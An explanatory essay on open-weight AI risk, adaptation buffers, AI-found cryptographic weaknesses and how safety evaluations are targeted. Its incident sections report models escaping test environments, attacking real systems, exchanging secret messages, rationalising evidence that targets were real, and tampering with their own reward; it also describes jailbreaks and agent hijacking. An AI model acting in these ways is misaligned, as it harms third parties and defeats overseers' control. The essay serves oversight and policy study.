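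OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored about as well as the released gpt-oss without browsing. The altered version usually scored highest, but by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't retrain the other companies' models in the same way, and that those models could also be more dangerous than their scores suggest, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

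The result of a worst-case test depends on how strong the attack is, and OpenAI designed this attack itself while wanting to release the model. But OpenAI also had better training methods than almost any outsider, which makes the result more convincing. The result is less useful for judging later models. Moonshot's hacking score rose from 33% to 81% in about three months, so a comparison from 2025 can't support a release in late 2026.

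### The adaptation buffer

Filtering and testing bind only the developers that choose to do them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that trying to indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous abilities would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Governments can track the few enormous frontier training runs. But a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, becomes cheaper to reach every year, so a ban would have to cover ever smaller developers and eventually people with gaming computers.

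Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that even with a scarce material to track, nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

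She proposes making use of the delay before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It can be written as

buffer = date of wide availability − date when defenders can see the ability coming

A defence is ready in time if preparing it takes no longer than the buffer. Anthropic's early partners for Mythos, for example, had about six months before GLM-5.3, by Anthropic's account, nearly matched that model at exploiting software flaws. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

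*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) examines what defenders could do once they accept that a capability will spread. It groups responses by when they intervene. For attacks on critical infrastructure, countries could agree to prosecute attackers, which might deter some of them. Operators could use AI to find and repair flaws, so that more attacks fail. Hospitals could install backup power and cities could practise restarting the grid, so that successful attacks do less damage.

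When time is short, this last group of measures has an advantage over the others because defenders can put them in place before anyone knows which flaw an AI model will find. A hospital's backup power, for example, works against any attack that cuts off the electricity.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out, and measuring the effect. They warn that institutions can be slow to act even when they understand the danger. Measures against smoking took decades after its harm was widely known. Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, and that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. In that case there would be no new release to delay, and perhaps no warning.

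### Cryptography as a test case

A discovery in late 2026 shows how much the two timescales can differ. Websites, banks and governments rely on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a connection that others can read. This cryptography is secure only while nobody can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number.

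On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. They reported the weaknesses to the US government but are keeping the methods and exact dates of discovery secret. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the research on newer cryptographic standards that Anthropic had published on 30 November.

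The National Security Agency (NSA) had already responded on 2 December. It called the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it also said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Both statements could be true if the weaknesses are real but still hard to exploit. Outsiders can't check this because the government hasn't identified the weaknesses.

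The recommended defence is to replace the vulnerable methods with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. The table combines the companies' plan with deadlines from The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* and Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

| What has to change | Deadline | Time from 2 December 2026 |
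|---|---|---|
| New purchases for US national security systems | 1 January 2027 | 1 month |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | First half of 2027 | Up to 7 months |
| US federal systems | 2030 | 3 to 4 years |
| Large organisations in the UK | 2035 | 8 to 9 years |

Some equipment is especially slow to change. Many devices use built-in cryptography to check that their basic software is genuine, and changing it may require replacing the hardware, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. An earlier change of encryption method took 23 years, according to the US standards agency NIST, as cited in a press release by Qryptonic (2025), a company that sells help with such changes.

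Open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly three to seven months in cybersecurity. If that lag is counted from 2 December, the ability to find these weaknesses would reach open weights between March and July 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI would finish protecting their own systems at about that time, and US federal agencies two and a half to almost four years later.

However, the lag is only a rough guide here, because it starts with a public release and these models were still unreleased. Some of the buffer had also passed before most defenders knew about it. The two companies and the government learned of the weaknesses first, while a small water utility could not have learned of them before December. The buffer therefore differs between defenders, and it may be shortest for those with the fewest resources.

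The seven-month lag was also measured on tests with many tasks, while finding a new weakness in cryptography is a single, very difficult piece of mathematics. Followers could take much longer to repeat it, even if their models match the leaders' in everyday hacking. But they now know that such a weakness exists. A thief could also steal the method without the model, and if someone publishes the method, attackers may not need a powerful model at all.

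Attackers can also collect encrypted data now and read it later, which the NSA says is already happening. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the resulting problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the cryptography takes y years and a working attack arrives in z years, some data will be exposed when

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for ten years, needs four years to replace its cryptography, and a working attack arrives in eight years. The hospital finishes four years before the attack, but a record it sent just before finishing must stay secret until year 14, and anyone who copied that record can read it from year 8. Even a lag of several years wouldn't protect it.

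Defenders have a head start because many began replacing their cryptography years ago for fear of quantum computers. The internet company Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances*. The long deadlines still matter because the remaining systems include much of the hardware that owners can't easily update.

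### What open weights add

Open weights also help defenders. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including older programs that get little attention. A security team may need a model to demonstrate that a flaw is real, a kind of request that the public version of Astra refuses. An open-weight model can do this while the team's code stays on its own servers.

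Researchers need the weights too. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study what filtering does inside them, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Bernardi and colleagues say open releases also encourage innovation, limit the market power of a few companies and spread decisions about AI among more people. They also list harms that have already happened, including fake sexual images of real people.

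A release can be dangerous and still change little, if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. The relevant quantity is therefore the added, or marginal, risk:

added risk = risk if the developer publishes the weights − risk if it doesn't

The alternatives include closed models, search engines and human experts as well as other open-weight models. By Moonshot's figures on one hacking test, the released K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was already available and had the highest score of any open-weight model. Without the filtering, K3.1 Pro would have exceeded that score.

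The US and British testing institutes provided a more independent baseline in July 2026 by testing Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model in this field, and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes also tested whether models could build attacks from software flaws. K3 failed on all 41 tasks to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded on an average of 20. Releasing K3 therefore made more attack capability available to anyone, but much less than releasing a leading model's weights would have.

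Judging each release only by the risk it adds allows small increases to add up to a large one. If developers accept any release that raises the best open-weight score by no more than three points, ten releases could raise it by 30 points without breaking the rule. Developers also need an absolute limit, such as the level at which a model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon.

The added risk also depends on when the weights are released. If a developer waits until most defenders have repaired a flaw, it can publish the same weights with less danger and delay their benefits by only a few months. Waiting works for flaws that a software update can fix, but much less well for cryptography, where the wait could last years and a competitor may publish a similar model first.

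## Where should safety evaluations be aimed?

A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to do so, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers can't examine every model in every form, and a result helps only if someone can still act on it. The four main candidates for testing are the leading developers' newest models before staff start using them, open-weight models at release, agents with their real tools, and specialised models that general tests miss.

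### The leaders' newest models

Pilz and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should start with the largest developers. Dangerous abilities such as advanced hacking probably require strong general performance, so the developers with the most compute will usually find them first. These developers are easier to oversee because there are only a few of them. The abilities they find will also reach other developers later, so testing one leading model can give early warning about many future ones. Pilz and colleagues want governments to require the leaders to test for dangerous abilities and share the results. Defenders could then prepare, perhaps by using the leader's model to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

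*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out a procedure for acting on the warning. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have analysed the ability the tests revealed and put safeguards in place. Pilz and colleagues point out that this works only while few developers have the ability, which at the current lag means months.

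Evaluating a model only just before release would be too late for some risks. Leading developers seem to hold recent models for one to four months before releasing them, and the models may already be working as agents on their developers' own code and servers during that time.

But a warning can also help competitors. Announcing that a model can break into power stations would show them that this is possible, much as o1 did for reasoning. The leaders may also miss dangerous abilities, since Pilz and colleagues accept that some may come to light only after many people have used a model.

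### When tests and training go wrong

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board during the test.

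Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 of the company's test runs found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, ran the test environment. The instructions told Claude to break into a fictional target and said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

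The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 noted the signs in its written reasoning and continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered whether it was on the real internet, but took the 2026 date on the systems as evidence that someone had staged them. An unreleased research model stopped when it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three cases.

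Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If a company reviews a random share f of its runs, its chance of seeing at least one of the six is

1 − (1 − f)⁶

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. Reviewing one run in ten would have had a 47% chance of finding at least one of the intrusions, and reviewing one in a hundred only a 6% chance. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

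The UK government's AISI also found models going beyond the limits of a test. In July, it had given models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and it later identified 19 such events. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI (2026), which also disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test at Irregular.

In Anthropic's and AISI's cases, the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would misbehave in ordinary internal use. But they show that a model can cause harm outside the company before anyone has finished testing it. Testers also need better containment, especially when several developers rely on the same testing firm.

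Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also acknowledged two alignment problems: the models had explained away inconvenient evidence and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal their environments by default, check them by having the model try to escape under supervision, and monitor every run as it happens.

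Some of the causes may lie in training, where a developer can look for them even earlier. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 practice environments that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward. It behaved less badly before this training. Anthropic had found problems in more than 10% of its real training environments that spring, though not all of these problems allowed cheating. Checking the training tasks could prevent some bad behaviour that testing the finished model would only detect.

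### Open-weight models and their altered versions

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can no longer change it for everyone. Tests of the leaders' models can't replace testing a follower's model before release, because the follower's model may have different abilities and weaker safeguards.

The American and British institutes mostly measure what these models can do, CAISI in several fields and AISI in hacking. CAISI also tests safeguards. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in material they read.

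The second result matters to any company that builds an agent on the model. The first is less useful for judging the danger from criminals with some technical skill, who can remove a model's refusals by retraining it. To measure that danger, testers have to alter the model themselves, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They can't try every alteration, but they could combine retraining with the best available harness.

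The main weakness of these tests is their timing. The institutes often publish their findings weeks after the weights are released, and they can't make a Chinese developer wait. Defenders can still learn from a late result how much time they have left, and hosting companies can use it to help decide which requests to filter.

### Agents with their real tools

The same model can look harmless or capable depending on its harness. When OpenAI introduced the SWE-bench Verified test of software repair in 2024, it noted that GPT-4 had solved 2.7% of the tasks in a related test with an early, simple harness and 28.3% with a better one. More recently, Mozilla found a gap of almost 22 points between two coding harnesses.

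OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. These tests can show what a model knows, but they give little idea of what it could do with a command line, a password and several hours to work.

Agents also have weaknesses that don't exist in the model alone. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. The combination worked about half the time and could have let the attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI could fix the flaws for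 all its customers at once, whereas the maker of an open-weight model has no control over the agents that others build with it.

The number of combinations is a serious problem for this approach. Ten models with five harnesses and four levels of permission give 200 agents to test, and an update to any part can make the results outdated. Testers can reduce the work by deciding what they want to know. They need the strongest harness they can find to learn how much an attacker could achieve, but the harness and permissions customers use to learn whether a product is safe for them.

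### Specialised models

A small model can be dangerous if it is very good at one thing. Pilz and colleagues mention AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Similar tools for designing biological molecules might help someone develop a weapon. Conversational tests can't measure this risk, because many of these models don't answer questions in English.

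Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants because of the danger. It has 40 billion weights and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, so the usual estimate (six times weights times letters) gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the compute used to train Kimi K2.5.

There are good reasons not to aim most safety evaluations at specialised models. Pilz and colleagues still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models. Many biological models are also useful in medicine, and their predictions don't give anyone the laboratory skill to act on them. Biologists would have to choose which models to test by subject and training data, since size is a poor guide. An agent could also use a specialised model as a tool, so testing the two separately might underestimate what they can do together.

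### How the law chooses its targets

The main laws choose models by training compute, and the American ones add a test of the developer's revenue.

| Law | Model threshold | Developer threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, including later training | Main duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | $500 million in annual revenue |

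Kembery explains that regulators like compute thresholds because the thresholds apply to only a few companies, a model's likely abilities can be estimated before training ends, and large data centres are hard to hide. He then lists five developments that weaken the thresholds: small models, hidden models, models that gain abilities from added tools or training, training spread over many places, and open weights.

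Training-compute thresholds can separate models with similar capabilities. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 have similar ECI scores, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's training compute is above the European threshold and Kimi K2.5's is below it, and that neither reaches California's. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a model that just reaches California's threshold will be matched a year later by one below the European threshold.

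The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its abilities justify it. Specialised models are harder to include, because the EU's rules cover general-purpose models and a model that produces only DNA sequences probably isn't one. A 2023 US executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Evo 2's training compute was about 22 times that threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

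The thresholds also do little about altered models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Retraining Kimi K2.5 on 300 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attacks on much smaller models, would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly one hundred-thousandth of its original training compute. The rule spares many harmless projects from paperwork, but it would also exempt someone who removes a model's safeguards.

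Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York require developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports Nathan Calvin's objection that the separate framework Anthropic wrote to comply with the law contains nothing binding on internal use.

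Incident reporting also has gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* says the scope of the EU's reporting duty is legally uncertain. OpenAI left one incident in May 2026 unreported, and it hasn't said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. An escape that does little damage may not count as a serious incident, even though it could give the best early warning.

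### Comparisons with models already available

Some rules let a developer do less if its model is no more dangerous than an existing one. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer normally needs independent outside evaluators for a model with systemic risk, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other difference that would increase the risk.

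The exemption saves testers from repeating work on near-identical models. But benchmark scores can't show that an open-weight release is as safe as a closed reference model, because publishing the weights removes the developer's control over the model. A developer that applied the exemption to such a release would have to explain why that loss of control doesn't matter.

The leaders' policies have contained a related exception. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall danger. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. According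 to Calvin, the current version goes further by abandoning Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

The rationale for these exceptions is that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The exceptions also depend on an accurate test of the competitor's model. A leader that relied on DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro instead of CAISI's could have relaxed its safeguards about six months too early. Independent tests of open-weight models can therefore affect how strictly the leaders safeguard their own models.

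### Evaluators inside the companies

Only people inside a company can examine a model before its staff use it. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. Anthropic planned to give them desks, entry badges and company laptops, according to Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

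An embedded evaluator can learn things that a test through an API can't reveal, such as what a model did during training or how employees responded to an alert. According to The Decoder, METR said after the Hugging Face incident that independent investigators would need to be able to run the models and reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents.

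On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In the same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

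Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

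Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees the assessors speak to and, in many cases, must approve the assessors. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement confirms the restriction on interviews. thezvi welcomes the choice of organisations and the agreements, but considers them weaker than what Altman promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi adds that the companies have trade secrets to protect, so even a developer with nothing else to hide has a reason to limit access.

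The agreements are still a large improvement on the investigation that followed the Hugging Face incident. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, or 18 working days in total, while Apollo's team will have around 500 working days. The three researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

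An evaluator's independence can also suffer when the developer pays or chooses it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules that would require outside evaluation of the most capable models. According to The Decoder, evaluators could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from picking the most lenient evaluator. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that embedded evaluators are also among the five principles Amodei wants in legislation. So far the arrangement depends on each company's consent, and neither Moonshot nor Zhipu has announced anything similar.

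### A calendar for one dangerous ability

The ability of Anthropic's Mythos models to find and exploit software flaws shows how the useful test changes over time. The last date in the table is an estimate.

| Date | Stage | Most useful test | Decision it informs | Who can still act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | First Mythos-class models inside Anthropic | Hacking tasks with the best harness, in a sealed environment | Whether staff and agents may use the model, and how to protect its weights | Anthropic |
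| April 2026 | Restricted release to about 50 partners | Searches for flaws in the partners' own software | Who gets access, and what to repair first | Anthropic, its partners and governments |
| 9 June 2026 | General release as Claude Fable 5 | Attempts to get around the safeguards, and tests of complete agents | Whether to release, restrict or withdraw the model | Anthropic and the US government |
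| By October 2026 | Near match by Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | Retraining to find the worst case | Whether to publish, filter or delay the weights | Zhipu until publication, then hosts and defenders |
| From publication to about a year later | Open weights on one server | Tests of compressed versions on ordinary hardware | Which defences are most urgent | Mainly defenders and the police |

In February only Anthropic could act, unless it told someone else. By April its partners could repair their software, but their tests would have shown little about programs none of them owned or used.

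In June the US government imposed export controls that forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline soon after their release. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which turned out to be asking the model to fix insecure code. Its repairs could show an attacker where the flaws were. thezvi argues that no developer could block this without making the model worse at programming. The government was able to withdraw the models because they were closed, but the test result alone wasn't enough to determine whether withdrawing them was the right decision.

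That option disappears when a developer publishes the weights. For a test to affect the decision,

start of test + length of test + time needed to act ≤ date of publication

Moonshot, for example, sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API for 12 days before publishing the weights. An outside tester who started on the first day and needed ten days would have left Moonshot two days to respond. The tester also couldn't have retrained the model through an ordinary API, so a worst-case test would have required Moonshot to share the weights privately. If developers gave trusted testers the weights a month or two before publication, the results could still change what the public receives.

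The last two stages may be only hours apart, because a compressed version of a model can fit on one server on the day of release, as Llama 3.1 405B did. Hacking ability takes longer to reach a single graphics card, perhaps a year if it follows the general pattern that Epoch AI found.

An early test gives defenders more time only if the developer shares the result. If Anthropic's tests had revealed the danger in February and it had warned its partners then, they would have had about eight months to prepare for GLM-5.3 instead of six. A small organisation outside the programme may also have learned of the problem in April, but without the model it couldn't look for the same flaws until Anthropic released Fable in June, and Fable's safeguards restricted some of that work.
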